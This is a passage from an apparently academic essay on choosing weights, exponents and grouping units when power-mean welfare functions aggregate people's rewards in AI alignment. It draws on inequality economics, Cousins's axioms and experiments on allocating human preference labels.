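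Another objection is that looking only at the worst-off share ignores gains to everyone else. A policy that gave type c a reward of 3 and everyone else 9 would be better than Y, but the two tie at α = 0.1. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) identifies this flaw and proposes an objective that doesn't needlessly harm better-served people. A power mean with a finite exponent avoids the flaw because every person's reward affects it.

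The worst-off share consists of whoever does badly under a given policy. It is not a community, and its members may have nothing in common. Hashimoto and colleagues concede that this share may differ from the groups that have historically suffered discrimination, and they call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. Someone who accepts Kymlicka's argument for group rights would say that the method protects badly served individuals but does not address a community's claim to its own culture.

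### How little data small subgroups have

Each new attribute divides the annotators into smaller groups. Five attributes with four categories each make 1,024 combinations, so a study of 1,000 people would have about one annotator per combination. Even with only three attributes, the PRISM study found no Asian women aged 45 to 54 for its American sample.

Searching through many small subgroups also turns up false alarms. Suppose rewards vary between people with a standard deviation of 2, and a developer examines 1,000 separate subgroups of ten people each. Even if every subgroup has the same true average, the lowest measured average will typically be about 2 points below it. A developer can guard against this by searching for badly served subgroups in one part of the data and measuring their rewards in another, but that leaves even fewer people for each measurement.

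The worst-off share has a related weakness, because it selects people by their low estimates. In the earlier example of 100 people with a true reward of 5 and noisy estimates, the worst-off tenth would appear to average about 3.3. Ten people chosen in advance would appear to average close to 5, because their errors would mostly cancel. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a similar problem with bad data, where an adversary can create a high-loss group that looks just like a minority. An annotator who clicks at random could have the same effect.

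Restricting protection to larger subgroups makes estimates more reliable, but it leaves out some of the people who most need protection. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) notes that unfairness is hardest to detect when a policy treats only one small group differently. Kearns and colleagues deliberately ignore very small subgroups because the data can't support a reliable judgement about them. Under a tolerance of 0.01, a classifier could pass even if it gave no positive decisions to a tribal nation with 1 per cent of the population. A developer who wants to protect that nation has to name it in advance and recruit enough of its members to measure how well the policy serves them.

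## When regrouping the same people changes the result

A developer who adds a tribal nation as a group can change which policy ranks first, even if everyone's rewards stay the same. Economists who measure poverty and inequality faced this problem long before AI developers, because their national figures have to be consistent with their regional ones. They identified several properties that a good measure should have, three of which apply directly to the choice of units.

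### Three tests from the study of incomes

Replication invariance means that copying the whole population any number of times leaves the measure unchanged. The British economist Hugh Dalton gave an early version, the "principle of proportionate additions to persons". In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920), he defined inequality as the total welfare that an equal distribution of the same income would produce, divided by the total welfare people actually have. Copying everyone multiplies both totals by the same number, so the ratio stays the same.

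Listing everyone twice doesn't change an equal-weight power mean, because each entry then gets half the weight. It does change a plain sum of powered rewards. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) describes a widely used family of such sums, called α-fairness. For a fixed set of people, a sum ranks policies the same way the power mean does, but it can't compare a system with 100 users to one with 200.

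Replication invariance, the requirement that copying the whole population leave the result unchanged, is a weak test. Dalton applied it to seven measures of inequality, and all seven passed. Power means over groups also pass with equal, square-root or size-proportional weights, as long as copying doubles the size of every group. Some people reject even this requirement, because copying a population that contains one very badly served person produces two of them, and someone who judges by the number of victims would call that worse.

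Decomposability is more demanding, because it requires that each group's size and welfare figure be enough to determine the overall figure, without the individual rewards. The median does not meet this condition. Two groups of three people with medians of 3 and 7 could have an overall median of 5 (if the rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 7, 7, 7) or 6.5 (if they are 1, 3, 9 and 6, 7, 8). Shorrocks (1984), in *Inequality Decomposition by Population Subgroups*, studied the matching condition for inequality, that the subgroups' sizes, means and inequality values determine the overall value. He showed that any measure meeting it is an increasing transformation of one that equals the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them.

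Subgroup consistency concerns the direction of change. Raise one group's welfare, leave everyone else's alone, and see whether the overall figure rises. Shorrocks and Foster (1991), in *Subgroup Consistent Poverty Indices*, called the property simple and attractive, and pointed out that many recently proposed poverty indices violated it. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives the mean income of the poorest 20 per cent as an example. A policy can raise that mean in every region of a country while it falls for the country as a whole. The same can happen to a developer who tracks the worst-off fifth of users in two regions of five people each:

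| | Rewards in region 1 | Rewards in region 2 | Worst-off fifth, region 1 | Worst-off fifth, region 2 | Worst-off fifth, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 6, 9, 9, 9 | 7, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| After | 3, 3, 9, 9, 9 | 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

Both regional teams would report progress, but the combined figure would get worse. The worst-off share therefore fails this test, even though regrouping can't change it, as noted earlier. A power mean over the ten people does better on this test. At $p=-1$, the first region scores 5 before and after, the second rises from 8.51 to 8.78, and the overall figure rises from 6.30 to 6.37.

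Max-min over individuals is decomposable, because the lowest reward overall is the lowest of the groups' lowest rewards. But it passes only a weak form of the consistency test, since a gain for a group that doesn't contain the worst-off person doesn't change the overall figure.

According to the handbook, power means (economists call them general means) are the only income standards that are subgroup consistent and satisfy some other basic properties. In *Is Economic Growth Good for the Poor?*, Foster and Székely (2008) gave a new characterisation of them and used them to track low incomes. They estimated the elasticity between growth in the ordinary mean and growth in a general mean that is sensitive to low incomes, and found that it was not significantly different from zero.

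### Cousins's axioms

The computer scientist Cyrus Cousins arrived at the same formula while looking for training objectives that treat groups fairly. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, starts from these requirements:

- Strict monotonicity: raising somebody's reward raises welfare.
- Symmetry: swapping people's names, along with their weights, changes nothing.
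- Continuity: tiny changes in rewards never cause sudden jumps.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: if some people get the same reward under both policies, the level of that reward doesn't affect which policy is better.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the ranking alone.
- Multiplicative linearity: doubling every reward doubles welfare.
- Unit scale: if everyone's reward is 1, welfare is 1.

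The first five axioms imply that welfare ranks policies by a weighted average of some power of the rewards, or of their logarithms. The last two leave only the weighted power mean. Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one never lowers welfare as long as the gap between them shrinks. Adding this principle restricts $p$ to 1 or below.

People would probably dispute independence of unconcerned agents more than any other axiom. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, notes that slightly different axioms lead to the Gini family, which weights people by their rank. Suppose the lowest of three rewards has a weight of ½, the middle one ⅓ and the highest ⅙. One policy gives Ana and Ben 1 and 12, and another gives them 5 each. If Cal gets 1 under both policies, the equal policy wins by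 3 to 2.83. If Cal gets 20 under both, the unequal policy wins by 7.83 to 7.5. Cal's reward doesn't depend on which policy is chosen, but it determines which one wins. Somebody who thinks that a person's position relative to others matters in itself may accept this, but most developers would probably find it odd.

Cousins acknowledges in the 2021 paper that weights may look antithetical to fairness, but argues that they can represent population sizes. If a group is split into parts that have the same reward, and its weight is divided between them, welfare doesn't change. Type a in the running example has 60 people and 60 per cent of the weight. Splitting it into two halves with 30 per cent each leaves policy X at 5.00 when $p=-1$. With equal weights, the same split would raise X from 3.43 to 4.00, because the well-served people of type a would have half the total weight instead of a third.

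Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, turns this reason into an axiom called weighted decomposability. For any fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$M(\langle u_1, u_2, \ldots\rangle;\, \langle w_1, w_2, \ldots\rangle) = M(\langle u_1, u_1, u_2, \ldots\rangle;\, \langle \alpha w_1, (1-\alpha) w_1, w_2, \ldots\rangle)$$

He considers this axiom and symmetry so natural that "it would be perverse not to assume them". They are natural, but they don't always prevent regrouping from changing the result, because they constrain the function that combines rewards and weights, not how a developer sets the weights. If a developer gives each of $g$ groups a weight of $1/g$, the function satisfies every axiom, but the weights still change whenever the list of groups does.

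The axiom also covers only splits into parts with equal rewards. In Cousins's worked example of utilitarian welfare, a group's entry is the ordinary average of its members' utilities, so a group may contain people with very different rewards. The axiom does not cover splitting a mixed group into types a and c, whose members get 8 and 2 under X.

### When regrouping makes no difference

A power mean over people does survive every regrouping, on two conditions. Each group's entry must be the power mean of its members' rewards with the same exponent $p$, and each group's weight must be its share of the population. Let group $g$ have $n_g$ of the $n$ people, and let its entry be

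$$m_g = \Big(\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

Raising $m_g$ to the power $p$ undoes the outer root, so combining the groups gives

$$\Big(\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, m_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} = \Big(\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

The group sizes cancel, and only the power mean over people remains. For $p=0$ the same steps work with logarithms. The argument works only if each person belongs to exactly one group, since overlapping groups would count some people more than once.

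Decomposability follows because the left-hand side uses only the groups' sizes and their own figures. Subgroup consistency also follows because, for any finite $p$, the total rises whenever one $m_g$ rises.

The running example illustrates both conditions. Suppose types a and c form one group of 70 and type b remains a group of 30. At $p=-1$ the merged group's own power mean under X is 70/(60/8 + 10/2) = 5.6. Combining this with type b's 4, using weights of 70 and 30 per cent, gives 1/(0.7/5.6 + 0.3/4) = 5.00, the same as the power mean over the 100 people. Under Y the merged group scores 5.25 and the combined result is 5.45, again the same as over people.

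If the developer uses the merged group's ordinary average under X, 7.14, the total becomes 5.78. If the developer keeps 5.6 but weights the two groups equally, the total becomes 4.67.

Both conditions are necessary in general. Suppose the result never depends on the partition. Putting everyone in one group gives that group's own figure, while putting each person in a separate group gives the power mean over people. These must be equal, so a group's figure has to be the power mean of its members with exponent $p$. If the members of each group all have the same reward, the power mean over people gives each group's reward a weight of $n_g/n$, so the grouped version must use the same weights to match it for all possible rewards.

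At $p=1$, regrouping the same people doesn't change the result if each group is represented by its ordinary average and weighted in proportion to its size. Pooled training, which weights each annotator's average loss by $n_i/n$, is an example. With equal or square-root weights, regrouping can change the result even at $p=1$. For example, under square-root weights, splitting type a into two halves raises its share of the total weight from 47.3 to 55.9 per cent.

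### Finer groups lower measured welfare

Many developers keep size-proportional weights and group means but set $p$ below 1. With these choices, dividing a group into smaller ones either lowers measured welfare or leaves it unchanged.

The proof rests on Jensen's inequality: for a function that bends downwards, the average of the function's values is never more than its value at the average. Take a group with mean reward $\mu$ and split it into parts. Let part $h$ hold a share $s_h$ of the group's members and have a mean reward of $\mu_h$, so that $\mu = \sum_h s_h \mu_h$. The claim is that

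$$\Big(\sum_h s_h\, \mu_h^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \le \mu$$

For $p$ between 0 and 1, $x^p$ bends downwards, so $\sum_h s_h \mu_h^{\,p} \le \mu^p$, and taking the root gives $\left(\sum_h s_h \mu_h^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} \le \mu$. For negative $p$, $x^p$ bends upwards, so the sum is at least $\mu^p$, but raising both sides to the negative power $1/p$ reverses the order and gives the same result. At $p=0$ the same argument works because the logarithm bends downwards, and in the max-min limit the lowest mean among the parts can't exceed the group's mean. The rest of the formula doesn't change when one group splits, so the total can't rise. It stays the same only if the parts have equal means or, in the max-min limit, if another group was already the worst-off.

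Under any partition, measured welfare therefore lies between the power mean over people and the ordinary average, which results from putting everyone in a single group. At $p=-1$ the range is 5.00 to 6.20 for X and 5.45 to 5.70 for Y. The ranges overlap, so the partition can decide which policy scores higher. A policy that gave everyone 5.8 would beat Y under every partition, because Y never scores above 5.70. Comparing the ranges is a useful check when the developer has an estimate for each person. With group data alone, the developer knows the top of each range but not the bottom.

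Regrouping also makes welfare figures hard to compare between reports. A developer who replaces 20 narrow groups with 5 broad ones will usually see measured welfare go up without any change to the model.

### The running example, regrouped

The table gives each policy's power mean at $p=-1$, with each group's entry equal to its members' ordinary average.

| Units | X, size weights | Y, size weights | X, equal weights | Y, equal weights |
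|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate people | 5.00 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 5.45 |
| a, b and c | 5.00 | 5.45 | 3.43 | 4.50 |
| a with b, c alone | 5.41 | 5.45 | 3.08 | 4.00 |
| b with c, a alone | 5.28 | 5.68 | 4.87 | 5.60 |
| a with c, b alone | 5.78 | 5.69 | 5.13 | 5.78 |
| Three groups of 60, 30 and 10, each with the same mix of types | 6.20 | 5.70 | 6.20 | 5.70 |
| Everyone together | 6.20 | 5.70 | 6.20 | 5.70 |

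With size weights, Y wins when each person is a separate unit, and X wins when a and c share a group. Merging b with c doesn't reverse the ranking, because both types do badly under X and their average is still low. Merging c with a does, because the 10 people with a reward of 2 become part of a group whose average is 7.14. Chen and Hooker give a formula for how many points a better-off person can lose, per point gained by a worse-off person, without lowering the overall score. At $p=-1$ this number is the square of the ratio of their rewards, so under X a point for someone of type c is worth 16 points for someone of type a. If the two share a group, a point counts the same for either of them.

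The row with three mixed groups should worry developers who use demographic categories. Its groups match those in the second row in number and size, yet the winner changes. Each mixed group averages 6.2 under X and 5.7 under Y, so a power mean over them equals the ordinary average for any exponent. The age brackets in the earlier example about short and long answers failed in the same way.

Equal weights produce larger swings. X's score ranges from 3.08 to 6.20, and the refinement result no longer holds, since separating a from b raises X from 3.08 to 3.43. Y wins every row with equal weights except the last two, but this doesn't show that the ranking is stable, because at $p=1$ merging b with c was enough to make X win.

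### Three measures of world inequality

The economist Branko Milanovic showed in *Worlds Apart* (2005) that conclusions about world inequality can depend on the choice of unit. He distinguished three concepts of inequality, which match three of the positions on stakeholder weights.

| Concept | What enters the measure | Weight | Trend in the late twentieth century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each country's average income | Equal | Rose |
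| 2 | Each country's average income | Population | Fell |
| 3 | Each person's income | Equal | High, with no clear trend |

Concept 1 rose because many poor countries, most of them much smaller than China, grew slowly or shrank. Concept 2 fell mainly because average income in China grew fast, and it rose when Milanovic excluded China. Concept 3 also includes inequality within countries, which was growing in China and several other large economies. In 2000, careful researchers could therefore have answered yes, no or hard to say when asked whether the world was becoming more equal. Milanovic's later estimates show inequality between individuals falling in this century as Asian incomes rose.

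The comparison is imperfect because Milanovic measured inequality rather than welfare. Part of the difference also comes from the data, since concepts 1 and 2 use national accounts and concept 3 uses household surveys. But the gap between concepts 2 and 3 has the same source as the refinement result, because national averages leave out inequality within each country.

Each concept suits a different question. Counting countries equally makes sense when asking whether poor countries are catching up, because each country's economic policy is one trial. This resembles the earlier case for weighting hospitals equally when a model is meant for hospitals that haven't joined yet. Only the individual measure shows how people are doing, and a developer who trains on national averages should not expect to learn that from them.

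### Households or people

Income statistics raise the same question on a smaller scale. Most people live with others and share at least some of their money, so statisticians usually collect income by household. The US Census Bureau's headline median household income counts each household once, regardless of size. The British government's *Households Below Average Income* series adjusts each household's income for its size and composition, then counts every person.

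Suppose two people with incomes of 10 and 30 live apart, so the average household income is 20. If they move in together, the average becomes 40 although neither earns more. Averaging over people instead of households avoids this jump, but the statistician must still assume how the couple share their income. If each partner is assigned half, both now have 20, and the power mean at $p=-1$ rises from 15 to 20. That rise reflects a real improvement if they do share equally, but if the richer partner keeps the money, neither is better off.

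Lawrence Haddad and Ravi Kanbur tested how much this matters in *How Serious Is the Neglect of Intra-Household Inequality?* (1990), using data on what individual members of Philippine households ate. Household averages considerably understated inequality, but changed the comparisons between types of household much less. This is mildly reassuring for developers, who need to rank policies more than they need to know the level of welfare. But rankings can still reverse, as one does in the running example, and reversals are most likely when two policies are close.

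### Hiding inequality on purpose

Defenders of group means can reply that the formula should sometimes ignore inequality inside a group. A donor to a country may leave its government to distribute the money, and a charity that supports families may not want to audit how they share meals. In both cases the group can move resources between its members after it receives them.

This argument applies poorly to AI systems. If a chatbot serves people of type a well and people of type c badly, those of type a cannot transfer any of the benefit to those of type c. The argument fits a client company better, because the company can compensate employees whom a new tool serves badly.

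A related argument relies on a community's right to settle its own affairs, as in Kymlicka's defence of group rights. That right supports using the community's own decision as its entry in the power mean. It doesn't support averaging the members' rewards, because the developer decides to do that without asking anyone in the community.

Grouping people is sometimes harmless because there is no inequality within the groups. Chen and Hooker note that in practice benefits often go to organisations, regions or demographic groups, and they extend their method to groups of given sizes. One of their test problems is where to place emergency shelters. If everyone in a neighbourhood is about equally far from the shelter, treating the neighbourhood as one unit with a weight equal to its size gives the same answer as treating its residents separately.

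A better argument for group means is that inequality between groups can be objectionable in its own right, for instance because it results from discrimination. Suppose one policy gives both members of one group 2 and both members of another group 8, and a second policy gives each group one member at 2 and one at 8. A power mean over the four people always gives both policies the same score, which is 3.2 at $p=-1$. Over group means, the first policy scores 3.2 and the second scores 5. Someone concerned about discrimination therefore has good reason to compute the score over group means alongside the score over people, which still counts the inequality inside each group.

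A more practical defence of grouping is that it reduces the effect of estimation error. If everyone's true reward is 5 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the power mean over people at $p=-1$ is about 4.8, because noise in the estimates lowers it just as real inequality would. Averaging the estimates within groups of 25 first gives about 4.99. A developer who has only a few comparisons per person may therefore get a more accurate result from groups, provided that the members' real rewards are similar.

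A developer who can estimate the spread of rewards inside each group can make each group's entry a power mean with its own exponent. This takes inequality inside groups into account without treating it exactly like inequality between groups. With a and c merged, a geometric mean within groups and $p=-1$ across them, Y scores 5.59 and X scores 5.50, whereas X won with ordinary averages within groups. The result still depends on where the group boundaries fall, because the two exponents differ, but the developer at least has to state how much inequality inside a group matters.

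## How weights and inequality aversion affect each other

A developer who chooses a very low exponent $p$ may still need to settle how much each group should count. A power mean ignores weights in the max-min limit, but their effect shrinks slowly as $p$ falls. At exponents such as −1 or −5, the weights can still decide which policy scores highest.

### Marginal priority

Suppose a developer can raise one unit's reward by a tiny amount. Per point of reward, the power mean rises by

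$$\frac{\partial M_p}{\partial u_i} = M_p^{\,1-p}\; w_i\, u_i^{\,p-1}$$

The factor $M_p^{1-p}$ is the same for every unit, so the comparison between units depends only on $w_i u_i^{p-1}$, the unit's marginal priority. The weight is a fixed multiplier. The other factor grows as the unit's reward falls, provided $p$ is below 1. Setting two units' priorities equal gives the break-even ratio:

$$\frac{u_i}{u_j} = \left(\frac{w_i}{w_j}\right)^{1/(1-p)}$$

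If unit $i$'s reward is below this fraction of unit $j$'s, an extra point for $i$ raises the power mean more than an extra point for $j$.

| Exponent | Break-even ratio for a unit with 1/9 of the other's weight | With 1/99 of the other's weight |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0$ | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| $p = -1$ | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| $p = -3$ | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| $p = -10$ | 0.82 | 0.66 |

At $p = 1$ there is no break-even ratio, because a point for the heavier unit always counts nine (or 99) times as much.

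Under size-proportional weights, these ratios arise because a one-point rise in the larger group's mean gives a point to nine times as many people, not because the weights are biased against members of small groups. Between two individuals, the worse-off one always has priority. Under group-equal weights, each member of the small group has nine times the weight of a member of the large one, and keeps priority until they are 9 times as well off as that person at $p = 0$, 3 times at $p = -1$ and 1.7 times at $p = -3$. Two developers who disagree about weights will therefore agree on more cases as $p$ falls. Even at $p = -3$, though, they disagree about who has priority when a member of the small group is 50 per cent better off than a member of the large one.

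### How slowly weights lose their effect

Let the worst-off unit have weight $w$ and reward $u_{\min}$. For negative $p$, the weighted sum inside the power mean is at least $w\,u_{\min}^{\,p}$, since the other terms are positive. Raising both sides to the negative power $1/p$ reverses the inequality, so

$$u_{\min} \;\le\; M_p \;\le\; w^{1/p}\, u_{\min}$$

As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, $w^{1/p}$ approaches 1, so the weight has less and less effect. For a weight of 1 per cent, $w^{1/p}$ is 100 at $p = -1$, about 2.5 at $p = -5$ and 1.58 at $p = -10$. So even at $p = -10$, a policy that leaves 1 per cent of people with a reward of 2 can have a power mean of almost 3.2.

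In the earlier example, the choice was either to give 99 people 10 and one person 1, or to give everyone 3. With equal weights on people, the person who would get 1 decides the outcome once $p$ falls below about −4.2. If that person were one of 10,000, $p$ would have to fall below about −8.4, and if they were one in a million, below −12.6. Each tenfold cut in a person's weight lowers the threshold in this example by about 2.1.

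Kim and colleagues, who proposed portfolios of policies, prove a related result for $N$ equally weighted stakeholders. The policy that is best at

$$p = -\frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

reaches at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best attainable power mean at every lower exponent, including the max-min limit. For $\alpha = 0.9$, that exponent is about −10 with three stakeholders, −44 with 100 and −131 with a million. The result follows from the bound above with $w = 1/N$, and the same reasoning covers unequal weights if one over the smallest weight replaces $N$. These are worst-case guarantees, and policies may stop changing much sooner. In a simulated disaster-relief problem with 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, a single policy reached 71 per cent of the best attainable value at every exponent up to 1, and a portfolio of two reached 90 per cent. All of their calculations weight stakeholders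 equally, so they don't show how much the portfolio would change under other weights.

An exponent low enough to make weights irrelevant has its own cost, since a single underestimated reward can then determine the policy.

### Trading weights against the exponent

In the running example, lowering the exponent favors policy Y, and so does moving weight from type a to types b and c. A developer can therefore end up choosing Y through either change. The table shows where the ranking reverses. It keeps the three types separate because merging them would change the figures.

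| Weights on a, b and c (per cent) | Y overtakes X when $p$ falls below |
|---|---|
| 90, 9 and 1 | −3.4 |
| 60, 30 and 10 (size-proportional) | −0.12 |
| 47.3, 33.4 and 19.3 (square root) | 0.81 |
| 33.3 each (group-equal) | Y wins at every $p$ up to 1 |

With size-proportional weights, X still leads 5.60 to 5.59 at $p = -0.1$, but Y leads 5.57 to 5.53 at $p = -0.2$. With equal weights, X leads only at exponents above about 1.8, which favour the better-off.

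Y wins throughout the last row because its running total of rewards, added from the worst-off type upward, is always higher than X's. X gives rewards of 2, 4 and 8, with running totals of 2, 6 and 14. Y gives 3, 6 and 6, with running totals of 3, 9 and 15. Economists call this pattern generalised Lorenz dominance. It means that X can be turned into Y in two steps, neither of which lowers any power mean with $p$ at or below 1. The first step moves 2 points from the type with 8 to the type with 4, giving 2, 6 and 6, which shrinks a gap without changing the total. The second raises the worst-off type from 2 to 3 without lowering any other type's reward.

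When we count people instead of types, the running totals cross. The worst-off 40 people receive a total of 210 points under Y and 140 under X. X catches up at the 75th person and finishes with 620 points to Y's 570. Neither policy dominates, so their ranking depends on the exponent.

Developers can run this check before they argue about $p$. For X and Y, the exponent matters only if twice the weight on type a exceeds twice the weight on type b plus the weight on type c. Otherwise Y wins at every exponent up to 1, so the disagreement over weights comes first here.

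### Weights and exponents when buying human labels

Ding and colleagues tested both settings in the task described earlier, deciding whose preferences to check with a limited budget for human labels. A persona's reward $U_i$ is the accuracy of its labels, from 0 to 1. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, maximises

$$J = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^{p}}{p}$$

with a logarithm replacing the fraction at $p = 0$. The constant $\varepsilon$, usually 0.5, keeps the scores safely above zero. The method repeatedly buys the label with the largest estimated gain, which is roughly the expected improvement in accuracy times $w_i (U_i+\varepsilon)^{p-1}$. That second term is the marginal priority, applied to the shifted score. Because the true answer is unknown until someone gives it, the method estimates the improvement from three other language models' predictions.

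They prove two things about the settings. One is that maximising the unweighted average can leave a group below a minimum that the budget could have met, which is why meeting group minimums can require the unequal weights described earlier. In a two-person version of their example, Ana's labels have an accuracy of 0.5 and Ben's 0.25, and the developer can buy one label, which would raise its recipient's accuracy to 1. The application requires Ana to be at 1. With equal weights at $p = 1$, the label goes to Ben, because he gains 0.75 and she gains 0.5. Ana gets it only if her weight is more than 1.5 times his. Lowering the exponent raises this threshold, because Ben is worse off. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, her weight must be more than twice his at $p = -1$ and more than 4.7 times his at $p = -5$.

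The other theorem says that if exactly one allocation of labels maximises the lowest accuracy, every set of positive weights leads to that allocation once $p$ is low enough. It gives a sufficient threshold:

$$p < -\frac{\ln(1/w_{\min})}{\ln\big((m^*+\varepsilon)/(m_2+\varepsilon)\big)}$$

Here $w_{\min}$ is the smallest weight, $m^*$ is the lowest accuracy under the max-min allocation, and $m_2$ is the best value of the lowest accuracy under any other allocation. $m^*$ and $m_2$ are usually very close, because moving one label barely changes anyone's accuracy. In the researchers' African collection, with 77 personas and 612 comparisons each, moving one label can lower a persona's accuracy by at most 1/612, so with the weights used there, the formula can't guarantee agreement at any exponent above about −1,350. Weights might stop mattering well before that, but the theorem gives little reason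 to ignore them at an exponent of −5.

The experiments confirm that weights still matter at $p = -5$. In four collections of simulated personas, the researchers collected labels for 20 per cent of comparisons and gave extra weight to a target group, a random tenth of the personas. At $p = 1$, doubling the target group's weight raised its accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points, but directed more than a third of the labelling budget to it and lowered accuracy for the average persona and the worst-off tenth. With the weight still doubled, setting $p = -5$ cut the target group's gain to about 4 points and recovered much of the loss elsewhere. The gain shrinks without disappearing because the exponent only partly offsets the extra weight. If target members reach an accuracy of 0.99 while others are at 0.90, the exponent reduces their twofold priority to about 1.4.

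Doubling a group's weight doubles its priority at given rewards in any dataset, but the effect of an exponent depends on how unequal the rewards are. Before any purchases in the African collection, average accuracy was 0.82 and the worst-off tenth's was 0.77. At $p = -5$, someone at the lower figure gets about 1.25 times the priority of someone at the average. In a set of survey answers from the American Midwest, the corresponding figures were 0.43 and 0.24, so the ratio of priorities is about 3.9. Doubling the target group's weight and lowering $p$ to −5 helped both the target group and the worst-off tenth in all four American regions tested, but the worst-off tenth lost slightly in three of the four simulated collections.

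Raising the constant $\varepsilon$ also shifts priority from the worst-off to the people with extra weight. With the same weights and exponent, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased the target group's accuracy in the African collection from 93.8 to 95.0 per cent and lowered the worst-off tenth's from 87.3 to 87.0 per cent.

Ding and colleagues also tried giving the extra weight to the tenth of personas whose preferences the model initially seemed to predict worst. That group gained 3.3 to 3.8 points, but the tenth that was worst off at the end scored 0.2 to 0.6 points lower, because the weights stayed fixed while other personas took that group's place at the bottom.

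All these figures measure the accuracy of the labels. When the researchers trained a small language model on the labels and tested it on new comparisons for the same personas, the target group's advantage almost disappeared. Doubling the group's weight and setting $p = -5$ changed its score by between −0.06 and +0.19 points, which could easily be chance. There was little room for improvement, since replacing every AI label with the true one raised the score by only 0.8 to 3 points. The "human" labels in these datasets also came from a model. The experiments are good evidence that the settings control who gets accurate labels, but only weak evidence that they control whom the finished system serves well.

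### Inferring the settings from decisions

An outside observer may want to infer a developer's priorities from its choices. Pardeshi and colleagues study this problem, with public health decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic as a motivating example. They assume the observer knows everyone's reward under each option and sees either a welfare score for each option or which of two options the decision-maker preferred.

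If the observer knows the weights but not $p$, the number of comparisons sufficient to predict new decisions grows with the logarithm of the number of people, $d$. If the weights are also unknown, it grows in proportion to $d \log d$, which is roughly 18 times as many comparisons for 18 people. These guarantees cover only predictions, so an observer could predict a decision-maker's choices well with the wrong exponent and weights.

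The researchers tested whether they could recover known weights and exponents, using reward functions that an earlier project had estimated for 18 stakeholders in a food-donation service. They chose an exponent and random weights, simulated noisy decisions, and fitted weights for every exponent from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1. With welfare scores and a true exponent of 2.72, the estimates approached the true values as data increased and noise fell. With pairwise choices and a true exponent of −1.62, the estimated weights also improved, but the estimated exponent varied more. The researchers suggest that changes in $p$ affect the fit less when $p$ is negative, and a further run at 1.62 gave more consistent estimates. A possible reason is that the power $1/(1-p)$ in the break-even ratio changes less as $p$ becomes more negative. It falls from 1 to 0.5 between $p = 0$ and −1, but only from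 0.17 to 0.14 between −5 and −6.

Searching for $p$ is also harder in general than in the running example, where X and Y change places only once as $p$ falls. With $d$ equally weighted people, the ranking of two options can reverse up to $d - 1$ times. Pardeshi and colleagues plot a case with six people in which two options tie at five values of $p$.

Different combinations of weights and $p$ give nearly the same rankings when all the observed decisions involve similar reward levels. Near policy X, a developer with size-proportional weights and $p = 0$ has the same marginal priorities as a developer with $p = 1$ and weights of 37.5, 37.5 and 25 per cent. Both would approve a change that gives each member of type b an extra point and takes 0.8 from each member of type a. At policy Y, where a and b both have 6, the developer with $p = 1$ would still approve the change, but the developer with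 $p = 0$ would reject it. An observer needs to see decisions at different reward levels to tell the two developers apart.

A stakeholder's weight can't be inferred from the choices if that stakeholder gets the same reward under both options in every decision. At a very low exponent, the worst-off person's reward determines almost every choice, so hardly any choice gives information about anyone's weight. A regulator who wants to know whether a developer gave a group extra weight should ask for the settings, because the choices may have several explanations.

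### Whether one setting can replace the other

For small changes around a given set of rewards, a developer can always choose weights that reproduce an exponent's priorities, as in the example near X. In general, though, neither the weights nor the exponent can substitute for the other.

With equal weights on people, every exponent below 1 gives priority to the worse-off of two people, and $p = 1$ treats them alike. Exponents in this range therefore cannot give extra influence to someone who is already better off, as the Ana and Ben example requires. Kymlicka's argument for group rights can also require extra influence for a community that is well served overall.

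Weights can't replace the exponent either. Suppose three policies give two people 9 and 1, 1 and 9, or 4 each. At $p = 1$, no choice of weights selects the third policy, because it scores 4 and the policy that gives 9 to a person with at least half the weight scores at least 5. At $p = 0$ with equal weights, the third policy scores 4 and the others score 3. If the developer can pick at random between the unequal policies, an even mixture gives each person 5 on average and beats all three policies at $p = 0$ with equal weights. But at $p = 1$, every mixture of the two unequal policies ties if the weights are equal, and if they are unequal, the best choice is always the policy that gives 9 to the person with more weight.

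Adjusting both the weights and $p$ can also count the same concern twice, as with square-root weights at $p = 0$. Type c has 10 per cent of the people, but under policy X at $p = -1$ it already gets 47 per cent of the total marginal priority with size-proportional weights. Group-equal weights raise that to 76 per cent.

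## Gaining influence by splitting, cloning or merging groups

Moving weight between types a, b and c can change which policy wins, and people who would benefit can sometimes shift the weight themselves. They may register one group as several, invent participants, or persuade whoever draws up the list of groups to merge their opponents' groups. The effect of these tactics depends on how the developer sets the weights.

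### What a split is worth

Suppose weights are proportional to group size raised to the power β, and a group of $n$ people registers as $k$ groups of $n/k$. Before the developer rescales the weights to sum to 1, the parts together have

$$k \times \Big(\frac{n}{k}\Big)^{\beta} = k^{\,1-\beta}\, n^{\beta}$$

Splitting therefore multiplies the group's total weight by $k^{1-\beta}$. With group-equal weights (β = 0), splitting into seven parts gives the group seven times the weight. With square-root weights, splitting into four parts doubles it. With size-proportional weights (β = 1), splitting has no effect. If β is above 1, splitting reduces the total weight and merging increases it.

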